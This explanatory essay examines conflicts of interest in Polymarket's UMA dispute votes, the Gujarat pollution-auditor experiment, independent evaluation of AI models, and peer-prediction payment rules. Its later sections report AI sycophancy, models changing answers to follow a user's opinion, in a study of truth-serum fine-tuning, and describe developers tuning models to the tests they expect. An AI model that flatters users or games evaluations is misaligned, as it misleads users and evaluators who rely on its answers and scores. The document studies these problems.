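A bet gives a voter a stake in the outcome, which can distort the vote, as a stake distorted the toll bridge owner's report. Polymarket responds that voters who go against a verifiable outcome lose tokens. UMA considers this penalty a minor protection and relies more on the price of its token. If voters corrupted a result, the price would collapse before they could sell, because staked tokens stay locked for a week.

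Both deterrents fit into one comparison. Let P be the chance that a holder's vote decides the outcome, B the payout from the bet, F the fall in the value of the holder's own tokens after a false ruling, and L the penalty. Voting falsely to save the bet pays if

P × (B − F) > L

The fall in value counts only when the vote is decisive, because otherwise the ruling and the fall would happen anyway. Treating L as certain makes the rules look slightly stricter than they are, since a holder whose false vote wins pays no penalty. The holdings, bets and 10% fall in the token's price below are invented, but the $0.51 price is the one Devor gives for May 2026.

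| | Small holder | Large holder | Large holder with a small bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staked tokens | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Value of the stake | $5,100 | $1,020,000 | $1,020,000 |
| Payout if the bet wins (B) | $1,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss if the token falls by 10% (F) | $510 | $102,000 | $102,000 |
| Penalty (L) | $5.10 | $1,020 | $1,020 |
| A false vote pays if P is above | 1% | 1% | Never |

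The small holder and the large one need the same chance of deciding the vote, but the large holder is more likely to have it. If 20 million tokens are staked, the large holder has a tenth of them and decides the outcome whenever other voters have put between 55% and 65% of the total on the same side. In a close dispute, the chance of that could easily exceed 1%. The small holder decides the outcome only if the other votes fall within 0.05 percentage points of the threshold. The penalty therefore deters small holders, whose votes rarely affect the outcome, more than large ones.

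The stronger part of UMA's argument is that large holders lose more when the token falls. This discourages biased votes when the bets on a question are small compared with the voters' holdings. But Devor put the value of all UMA tokens at roughly $46 million, and a single Polymarket question can attract several times that in trading. Trading volume overstates what anyone stands to win, since the same contracts change hands many times. Still, a holder may well have more money in a bet than in the tokens used to judge it.

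UMA also says that an attacker would need to buy 65% of all its tokens and then persuade a majority of voters. That would cost about $30 million at the May price, and probably more because buying that many would push the price up. But the same FAQs set the threshold at 65% of staked tokens. Voters who already hold tokens don't have to buy any, and they can win with a minority stake if enough others expect them to win.

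### What analysts found in 2026

Several newspapers studied the votes in May 2026. Each vote and each bet leaves a record on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that identifies accounts, known as wallets, but not their owners. An analyst can look for links between wallets that voted and wallets that bet.

The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). The newspaper also found that at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome in roughly one dispute in five, and that the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes.

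Devor's analysis for Barron's covered a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that went to a UMA vote over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the same question, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

That is 72% of votes, against about 20% in the Journal's analysis. Chance in drawing 50 questions can't account for the difference, since the sample is compatible with a true rate of roughly 58% to 83%. The Journal may have missed some links between wallets, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because it matched most active voters to an account. If interested voters are spread randomly across disputes, 72% corresponds to an average of about 1.3 per dispute and 20% to about 0.2, so the Journal would have had to miss around five in every six interested voters. The two newspapers probably also differed in what they counted as a stake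 or in which months they covered, but the published descriptions don't give enough detail to tell.

The perfect match between votes and bets is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a trader who honestly believes the answer is "No" will both bet and vote "No". Some voters may also have placed their bets after deciding how to vote. Better evidence would come from comparing voters with and without bets on the same question, or from finding voters who changed sides after selling their contracts.

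Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicting votes were too small to have changed any outcome. That could be true if those votes are subtracted from the count, but the voters may also have influenced others by arguing on Discord or announcing their choices. The market on Trump and Xi suggests that one large holder's announcement can matter a good deal.

Nicole and Pogkas of Bloomberg, in *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, found that nine wallets held enough tokens to sway or determine outcomes. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that they hold half the voting power. That is enough to block an outcome, which takes 35%, but not to impose one, which takes 65%. UMA's rules allow a vote to be deleted after four rounds without a result.

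Concentrated token ownership and conflict of interest are separate problems. A large holder with no bet on the outcome has good reason to protect the token's value, and might be a better judge than a crowd of small holders. But nobody knows who owns the nine wallets, so traders can't tell whether the owners have bets.

### Ukraine's minerals and Strategy's bitcoin

In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* puts the market's size at $7 million. UMA voters settled it as "Yes" in late March, but the two governments didn't sign an agreement until 30 April. A widely repeated analysis of blockchain records attributed about 5 million tokens, or a quarter of the votes, to one holder with three accounts. Polymarket told users that the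 result contradicted its own clarification, but gave no refunds because it did not consider this a market failure.

A quarter of the votes can't produce a 65% majority, so many other voters must have chosen "Yes". Some may have thought it was correct, since Ukrainian officials had said in February that they had agreed terms, and the title used the word "agree", not "sign". Others may have expected the large holder to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. It's impossible to tell these explanations apart from the votes alone, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to find out what informed people believe.

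In the second case, everyone accepted the main facts. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds a very large amount of bitcoin, and Polymarket users bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, for an average of $77,135 each. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that this was its first sale since 2022.

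Traders who had bet on "Yes" pointed out that the sale happened before the deadline. Their opponents replied that nobody had confirmed it in time. On the day of the filing, Polymarket added a note to the question: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." The UMA vote then upheld "No", as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports. Versions of the question with deadlines in June and December had already paid out on "Yes".

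| Reading of the question | What had to happen by 31 May | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the sale | Strategy sells bitcoin | Yes |
| Date of confirmation | Strategy or another accepted source confirms a sale | No |

Most people would read the title as being about the sale, and the filing arrived only a day after the deadline. The second reading has some merit, because a market has to close at some point and a deadline for evidence stops people from waiting months for a late disclosure. But a market with such a deadline should state it clearly before anyone bets.

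Under Polymarket's rules, a clarification can't change the fundamental intent of a question. Here, the note settled the disputed point after the deadline had passed and traders knew what each reading would pay. It also made it obvious which answer most voters would choose. A voter who preferred the first reading could still have voted "No" because they expected it to win, so the vote is poor evidence of how token holders understood the question.

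While the dispute awaited a vote, a "Yes" contract cost 12 cents, even though the filing had already confirmed the sale. One trader had paid $19,610 for contracts that would have brought in about $200,000. Another lost half a million dollars, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. In July, two traders sued Polymarket for breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

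Even without the voters who had bets, the rest would still have had to decide which reading to use. The same is true of the $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran, where the two countries had announced an interim agreement and the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Bets probably do the most damage in disputes like these, because a voter can choose the more profitable reading and still have a respectable argument for it.

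### The case for voters who trade

Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the past year, so the bond system settles nearly all of them without one. Some traders who lose money on a close call will complain even if the ruling is fair, so an angry campaign by losing traders isn't good evidence that a ruling was wrong.

But the percentage counts a tiny market the same as a huge one. Briefs (2026) reports that 230 contracts, with more than $1 billion in combined trading volume, were contested in April 2026 alone. If Polymarket's total includes its many short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices, which a price feed settles automatically, the share also understates how often questions that need human judgment end in a vote. The possibility of a vote can also influence markets that never reach one, because a proposer has to consider how token holders would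 rule if somebody objected.

A voter who calls himself Scout admitted regularly voting on questions he had bet on, and gave the Wall Street Journal a blunter defence of the practice. Chepkova reports that he said the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". UMA.rocks had removed him as a member over allegations of market manipulation.

He has a point about motivation. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, about eleven a day. Someone with 10,000 staked tokens earns roughly $70 a month at UMA's advertised annual rate of 17%, and stands to lose about $5 on each vote. That isn't enough to pay for careful research into a war in Lebanon or a company's filings. Voters can't ignore the questions either, because missing all 354 votes would have cost them about 30% of their stake. A voter without a bet therefore has a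 strong incentive to find out quickly what the majority thinks and agree with it.

A trader with $20,000 at risk will read the rules and look for evidence, but the same stake is a reason to ignore that evidence when voting. Traders could instead present evidence without voting, much as the parties to a lawsuit argue their case without sitting on the jury. They can already do this in the Discord debates. Scout's choice between conflicted traders and ignorant outsiders is therefore too narrow, though it fairly describes the incentives UMA offers today.

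### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to bar people from voting on questions they have bet on. Because the blockchain is public, software could check whether a voting wallet also holds contracts on the same question. But a trader can bet from one wallet and vote from another, and neither shows the owner's name. A ban would therefore catch only people who are careless or who see nothing wrong with voting on their own bets. Polymarket would have to verify voters' identities to catch anyone else.

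If the penalty were 10% of the stake instead of 0.1%, none of the holders in the earlier table would gain by voting falsely to save their bets. But UMA penalizes voters for disagreeing with the majority, not for being inaccurate, so a larger penalty differs from multiplying the payment for accuracy, which reduces the distortion when a forecaster has a stake in the outcome. An honest voter who was in the minority ten times would lose about 65% of their stake, and everyone would have a much stronger reason to guess what the majority will do.

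Rupert Freeman, Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock proposed a different scheme in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016). They assume that the people who decide the outcome may have bets on it. The market uses trading fees to pay these arbiters by peer prediction, which scores each arbiter's report against those of other arbiters. Under certain conditions, the payment for a truthful report outweighs what an arbiter could gain by shifting the outcome.

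The size of those payments depends on how much influence each arbiter has. Suppose 100 arbiters each have one vote, and a contract pays 1 cent for each "Yes" vote instead of all or nothing. An arbiter with 1,000 contracts could then gain $10 by voting falsely, so the reward for honesty must be worth more than $10. With 200,000 contracts the gain is $2,000, and offering all 100 arbiters at least that much would take $200,000, or 0.33% of $60 million in trading.

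These sums are affordable, but the scheme needs to limit how many contracts each arbiter holds and how many votes each person controls. UMA has neither limit, since anyone can buy more votes. Truthful voting is also only one stable outcome when people earn money by matching others, so arbiters could still settle on another way of voting. And if a question has a clear answer, it would be odd for a contract to pay 93 cents because seven arbiters voted the other way.

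Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, makes the final decision in disputes over its own markets. It is registered with the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and follows rules filed there. The company told Barron's that it tries to avoid disputes by writing contracts that cover every scenario. An exchange that only matches buyers with sellers normally has no bet of its own, and traders have a named company to sue. But the exchange may still want to please its biggest customers or avoid an embarrassing correction. Domer, a trader who has used prediction markets since 2007, thinks neither company has solved the problem.

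Chepkova writes that using outside voters as judges also strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore platform beyond the regulator's reach. On Polymarket's newer American platform, a company team resolves the questions, according to Polymarket Guide's *What is an Oracle?* The international platform, where most trading takes place, still uses UMA.

A bet doesn't need a judge when a number answers the question. Polymarket settles its bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall by comparing two average prices from the same data feed. Hyperliquid, a competing platform, has software check each of its outcome markets against a source named in advance. These methods can't establish whether a peace agreement is permanent, and somebody still has to choose a source that nobody can manipulate.

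AI arbiters could handle questions that need some reading and judgment. A language model has no bet on the answer, although the person who runs it or writes its instructions might. Testing one is difficult because the obvious answer key is UMA's past votes, which may be wrong. If an arbiter agreed with 90% of those votes and 95% of them were correct, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the voters' mistakes it repeated. A model trained to match the votes would learn to repeat those mistakes.

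A better test would use disputes whose answers later became clear, and people without bets would decide the rest under rules written in advance. Even that wouldn't settle the Strategy case, because a model can apply either reading consistently, but somebody has to tell it whether the sale or the confirmation must come before the deadline.

### What Polymarket has changed

Polymarket's most measurable reform limits who can propose outcomes. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) covers the August 2025 decision to accept proposals only from approved users. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. By November 2025, the list had 177 approved addresses, chosen for their past accuracy. Polymarket decides which markets use the list, but still states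 in its general instructions that anyone can propose an outcome.

Fewer careless proposals should mean fewer pointless disputes, but voters can still have bets on the disputes they decide. The number of disputes also didn't stay down for long. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration that year, more than in all of 2025.

The changes since June 2026 are mostly technical. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a July security review, covers new software linking UMA to the second version of Polymarket's contracts. The software keeps a permanent record of clarifications and gives UMA more control over how it opens and reopens a question. The review also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a market if the usual process gets stuck. The Defiant had reported in June that Polymarket couldn't override a vote, so this power could become important,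 depending on when the company is willing to use it.

In November 2026, Polymarket's rules still sent a question to UMA's voters after a second objection, and the typical bond was still $750. Shayne Coplan, the company's founder, had called the process "messy" in March and said improvements were coming. Polymarket also plans its own token, which might replace UMA in disputes, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. If the new token also gives the most votes to whoever buys the most, and lets them vote on questions they have bet on, it will have the same weaknesses.

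## Pollution auditors paid by the plants they inspect

Pollution is easier to check than a disputed Polymarket question because someone else can measure the same chimney again. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, they changed how auditors got work and pay, and compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

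### Readings just below the limit

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A bad report could get the plant fined or closed, but the plant decided whether to hire the auditor again.

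Auditors could lose their licences for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, judging by prices, many auditors appeared to be skipping some measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The auditors' readings also looked suspicious. The limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% were above it.

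This pattern could have arisen without auditors lying. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. To check, Duflo and colleagues sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The staff found only 19% of plants just below the limit and 59% above it. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had, which makes sense if auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring.

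### The reform and its effects

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

Plants in the reformed system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported. College staff then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew this could happen, but in the first year the repeat readings didn't affect their fee.

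In the second year, accuracy determined pay. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000. An audit firm with ten of these plants would lose 175,000 rupees by falling from the top group to the bottom one. But because auditors were ranked against each other, half would have earned the top rate even if all had understated pollution.

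Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The percentages for all pollutants come from the study's regression estimates.

| Measure | System | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles at 75–100% of the limit | Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Particles at 75–100% of the limit | Reformed | 39% | 14% |
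| Any pollutant within its limit | Ordinary | 85% | 56% |
| Any pollutant within its limit | Reformed | 67% | 62% |

Auditors in the ordinary system overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points, compared with about 5 in the reformed system. The cluster of particle readings just below the limit shrank but didn't disappear.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the reform, because the same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check their work.

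About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the reduction in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants combined, which makes the evidence on air look stronger than it is.

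Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations, because plants slightly above the limit risked little from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

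The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are real, because the same plants had a history of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment and repeat checks each contributed. The sample had too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected some parts to do little by themselves. If repeat checks were the only change, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired. If the only change were a higher fee, an auditor could skip the measurements and keep the money.

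Pay for accuracy started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for repeat checks is weaker. Auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate at plants in the ordinary system, presumably because they realised that checks could happen there too.

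The higher fee alone probably didn't make auditors honest. They received about 21,000 rupees more per plant than in the ordinary system, but taking and analysing the samples cost them about 26,000 rupees more, so on average an auditor who switched from inventing readings to measuring them earned less per plant.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including extra monitoring and the plants' spending on pollution control, and brought benefits of about $7,300. They call these figures tentative. The benefits depend on uncertain estimates of the damage from pollution, and the costs include the equipment plants bought but not the expense of running it.

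### Gujarat after the experiment

Gujarat adopted the main reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. According to 3ie, which funded the evaluation, academic experts also recheck auditors' work.

Later results are less clear. In 2022, India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues* describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from government inspections and continuous monitors. Only six reports included a plant's total emissions, and five of those totals were wrong. The review included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants in the experiment, and readings from different days can differ without any misreporting. The review therefore doesn't show that the reform stopped working, but auditors with no reason to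 please a plant can still do poor work.

Random assignment is useful for stopping a plant from picking its auditor, but it is a poor way to find the worst polluters. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a companion experiment that doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The paper estimates that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because the regulator visited the plants it expected to be dirtiest.

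India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. But if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that this replaces one possible bias with another, particularly when the government owns the company. The colleges that repeated the measurements in Gujarat had no such interest in the result.

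### Who pays the people who test AI models

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models mostly choose and pay their own outside evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the credit ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. That should give evaluators better information, but they will still depend on the company.

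Kalkar and colleagues propose a remedy very similar to the one in Gujarat. Developers would have to pay into a common fund, and its administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. A separate body would review a random sample of evaluations, plus high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper on AI audits, had already drawn on other industries to recommend having a regulator choose the auditor or paying auditors from a central fund.

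Laws have not gone that far. California's new system for approving evaluators doesn't require developers to use one. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of them. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people. If developers respond as the Gujarat plants did, honest reports would mostly change the behaviour of those close to that threshold.

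Even an evaluator with no financial stake needs the developer's cooperation, because developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects public appointment of private auditors to reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that these auditors may get less access than a public body would. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting an arbitrator order access and letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence, so that a developer couldn't get a good result by withholding information.

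### Choosing the test at random

Developers can also train a model for whatever a test covers, even if the evaluator is honest. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, proposes randomising which tasks count. Suppose an evaluator has 50 tasks, and the developer knows of 100 that might matter. If the evaluator publishes its list, the developer has a reason to work only on those 50. If the evaluator keeps the list private and scores one task at random, the developer does best by preparing for every task that might be on it, possibly including some the evaluator has never thought of.

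The advantage fades as the developer sees which tasks come up. Let N be the number of tasks that matter, m the number of scored tasks the developer has seen, and B the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. If the developer starts with an accurate idea of which tasks matter, the loss from its specialising is at most

4B × m / (m + N)

With 1,000 tasks and 20 scored per round, this limit is 0.36B after five rounds. With five tasks per round, it is about 0.10B, but the scores are about twice as noisy. Once the number of tasks the developer has seen reaches a third of the total, the limit reaches B and guarantees nothing, since the loss can't be larger than B. That takes 17 rounds with 20 tasks each, or 67 with five. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can counteract this by continually adding tasks it had missed.

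Their model assumes that the evaluator acts in society's interest, which the auditors in Gujarat weren't doing. Random tasks and random assignment of evaluators therefore solve different problems, and a testing scheme could use both.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and closely tied to the developers' staff. Random assignment stops a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator, but it doesn't help much if nearly all evaluators share the same mistaken views.

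An AI system can also change more between two tests than a chimney does in ten days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that new tools, filters or instructions can make an audit out of date even when the underlying model is the same. Gujarat had a milder version of this problem, because plants knew the audit dates and could run their pollution controls on those days. The paper suggests that auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use.

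Rerunning a test can expose an evaluator who invented or misreported a result, but it can't show whether the test measures the intended danger. Two evaluators could honestly run the same test, get the same score and both wrongly conclude that a model is safe. The college staff in Gujarat could measure what was coming out of a chimney, but for many questions about AI models no validated method exists. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to say when they lack one.

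Paying for accuracy is then hard to copy. Paying evaluators for agreeing with one another would tempt them to guess the majority view, as it does UMA's voters, unless the payment rule somehow rewarded honesty without an answer key. A flat fee from a central fund avoids this and removes the reason to please the developer. But it pays the same for careful and careless work, and the administrator may have no way to tell them apart without a reliable repeat measurement.

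## Paying for truthful answers when nobody can check them

UMA's voters earn money by matching the majority, so a voter who expects to be outvoted has a reason to hide their opinion. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules meant to avoid this. They also score each answer against other people's answers, so nobody needs to know the correct one, but they don't simply pay for agreement.

Suppose a website asks diners whether they liked a famous restaurant. A diner who enjoyed the meal thinks the next diner has a 90% chance of enjoying theirs. A disappointed diner is less optimistic, but still thinks the chance is 70%. If the site paid people for giving the same answer as the next diner, the disappointed diner would say "liked it", because they expect that answer to match 70% of the time.

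Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better rule in 2005. The site treats each answer as a forecast of the chance that the next diner will say "liked it", which is 90% if the answer is "liked it" and 70% if it is "disliked it". It then pays for the forecast's accuracy with a proper scoring rule. One such rule is the quadratic score 1 − (o − q)², where q is the forecast and o is 1 if the next diner says "liked it" and 0 otherwise. Under this score, the disappointed diner expects 0.79 for answering honestly and 0.75 for lying, while the satisfied diner expects 0.91 for honesty and 0.87 for lying. Both do best by being honest, as long as they expect the next diner to be honest too.

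But the site must know the 90% and 70% figures before it asks anyone, and for a new question it usually won't.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT published a rule that gets the missing figures from the respondents themselves, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also forecasts what share of people will give each answer. The score has two parts:

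answer score = ln (actual share of the answer / average predicted share)

forecast score = sum over all answers of [actual share × ln (predicted share / actual share)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions. The answer score is positive if more people gave the answer than the group predicted. The forecast score works as a proper scoring rule. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The organiser chooses a weight for the forecast score, and the total is the answer score plus the weighted forecast score.

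Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, and everybody had predicted 50% for each. Those who chose A get an answer score of ln (0.6/0.5) = ln 1.2 = 0.18. Those who chose B get ln (0.4/0.5) = ln 0.8 = −0.22. Every forecast scores

0.6 × ln (0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × ln (0.5/0.4) = −0.02

With a weight of 1, the totals are 0.16 for A and −0.24 for B. These add up to zero over 100 people, as they always do with that weight.

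Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use a survey about exaggerating tax deductions to explain why the honest answer should be the one that is more common than people predicted. People who have exaggerated their deductions tend to think it is more common than other people do. Suppose, using invented percentages, that they put the share at 60% and everyone else puts it at 40%. Someone who has exaggerated then expects 60% of the group to predict 60% and the rest to predict 40%, for an ordinary average of 52%. Since they believe the true share is 60%, they expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. By the same reasoning, someone who hasn't exaggerated expects "no" to be more common than predicted.

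This also works for people who know they are in a minority. If exaggerators estimate that 30% of people exaggerate and others estimate 20%, an exaggerator expects the average prediction to be 23%. "Yes" will probably be the minority answer, but it should still be more common than predicted. Paying for agreement would push this person to say "no".

A low score doesn't mean somebody lied. Weaver and Prelec compare a low score to a wrong answer in an exam, where candidates still do best by giving the answer they believe.

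### What honest answers depend on

Prelec proved that honesty is each person's best policy if everyone else is honest and forecasts well. The group must be so large that no single answer noticeably changes the share of people giving each answer. People must also start with the same beliefs about how common each answer is and update those beliefs correctly from their own answer, so two people who give the same answer should make the same forecast. Given the true shares in the population, people's answers must be independent of each other.

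Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. People who give the same answer often make quite different forecasts, and it is hard to know what someone believed about a question before considering their own opinion. Researchers could at least use the forecasts to check whether people share a starting belief, but according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, no study has reported doing so.

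The serum may still work reasonably well when its conditions aren't met. Weaver and Prelec showed 133 people 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which they recognised. In one group, the third of participants with the best serum scores won $25 each, while in a control group the winners were a random third. Some people in both groups also got 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. People paid for their serum scores claimed to recognise about as many real items as the control group but fewer invented ones, even when they were also paid to exaggerate.

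The 10 cents gave people a small stake, since claiming all 24 invented items would have earned them $2.40. Participants had also heard that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, which could have made them more careful by itself. A later experiment partly answers this objection. People who were paid based on the serum without any explanation claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the scores.

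### Training a language model with the serum

A language model can answer the same question many times, so it can easily provide the serum with a large group of respondents. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses this to train models against sycophancy without telling them any correct answers.

Each prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, each with an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would say "true". The serum scored the responses against one another, with a weight of 1, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

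Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a sycophantic response, one that follows the user whatever the model believes, earns less on average than an honest one when the group is large enough. If all the other responses are honest, an honest response earns a total of zero on average and a sycophantic one earns less. If every response has the same chance of following the user, honest responses earn more than zero on average and sycophantic ones still earn less.

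In the mixed case, the proof assumes that the forecasts account for the sycophancy. Suppose 30% of honest responses would be "true", the user says "true", and half of the responses copy the user's answer. The actual share of "true" responses is then 50% + 15% = 65%. If the forecasts are still 30%, the user's answer scores ln(0.65/0.30) = 0.77 and the opposite answer scores ln(0.35/0.70) = −0.69, so training would make the model more sycophantic.

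Mytsyk and colleagues expect this to correct itself, because accurate forecasts also earn more reward, so the forecasts should improve before the answers do. They predicted that sycophancy would rise briefly at the start of training, and it did in four of five runs, though this could be noise. They don't prove that training ends with an honest model.

In the main experiment, they trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. Before training, the user's opinion changed about 23% of its answers. The table compares the serum with four methods that use correct answers. Synthetic data means training on correct answers to questions that include made-up user opinions. Pinpoint tuning adjusts only the parts of the network most responsible for sycophancy, and SMART rewards good reasoning paths found by a search.

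| Training method | Answers the user's opinion changes | Rise in accuracy when the user gives an opinion | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | 4% | 13 points | 9.4 |
| Synthetic data | 1% | 22 points | 0.1 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | 19 points | 0.1 |
| SMART | 17% | 0 points | 1.1, without the search |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | 17 points | 6.9 |

This is a good result for a method that never uses a correct answer. When correct answers are available, though, synthetic data did better with about an eightieth of the compute. Of four other small models, only Phi-3 became significantly less sycophantic on these questions, and only when the prompt asked for a forecast. The researchers also had to use accuracy to choose which version of Phi-3 to test, and measuring accuracy requires the correct answers.

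It is also unclear why the method works. Rewarding only the forecasts reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full score, even though the forecast score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. The prompt may have discouraged agreement by itself, because it told the model it would be rewarded for answers more common than expected.

Two other payment rules make the results even harder to explain. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) describes a rule that pays people for matching one other respondent, and pays more when that answer has been rare so far. If 80% of past answers were "true", a match on "true" might pay 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a match on "false" 1/0.2 = 5. In tests by Mytsyk and colleagues, this rule reduced sycophancy by 15 percentage points without requiring forecasts. Robust BTS, a version of Bayesian Truth Serum with stronger guarantees for small groups, didn't reduce it at all. They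 suspect that the higher payment for rare answers explains why Peer Truth Serum worked and Robust BTS didn't. That would fit these two results, but it wouldn't explain why rewarding forecasts alone also worked. They ran each experiment only once.

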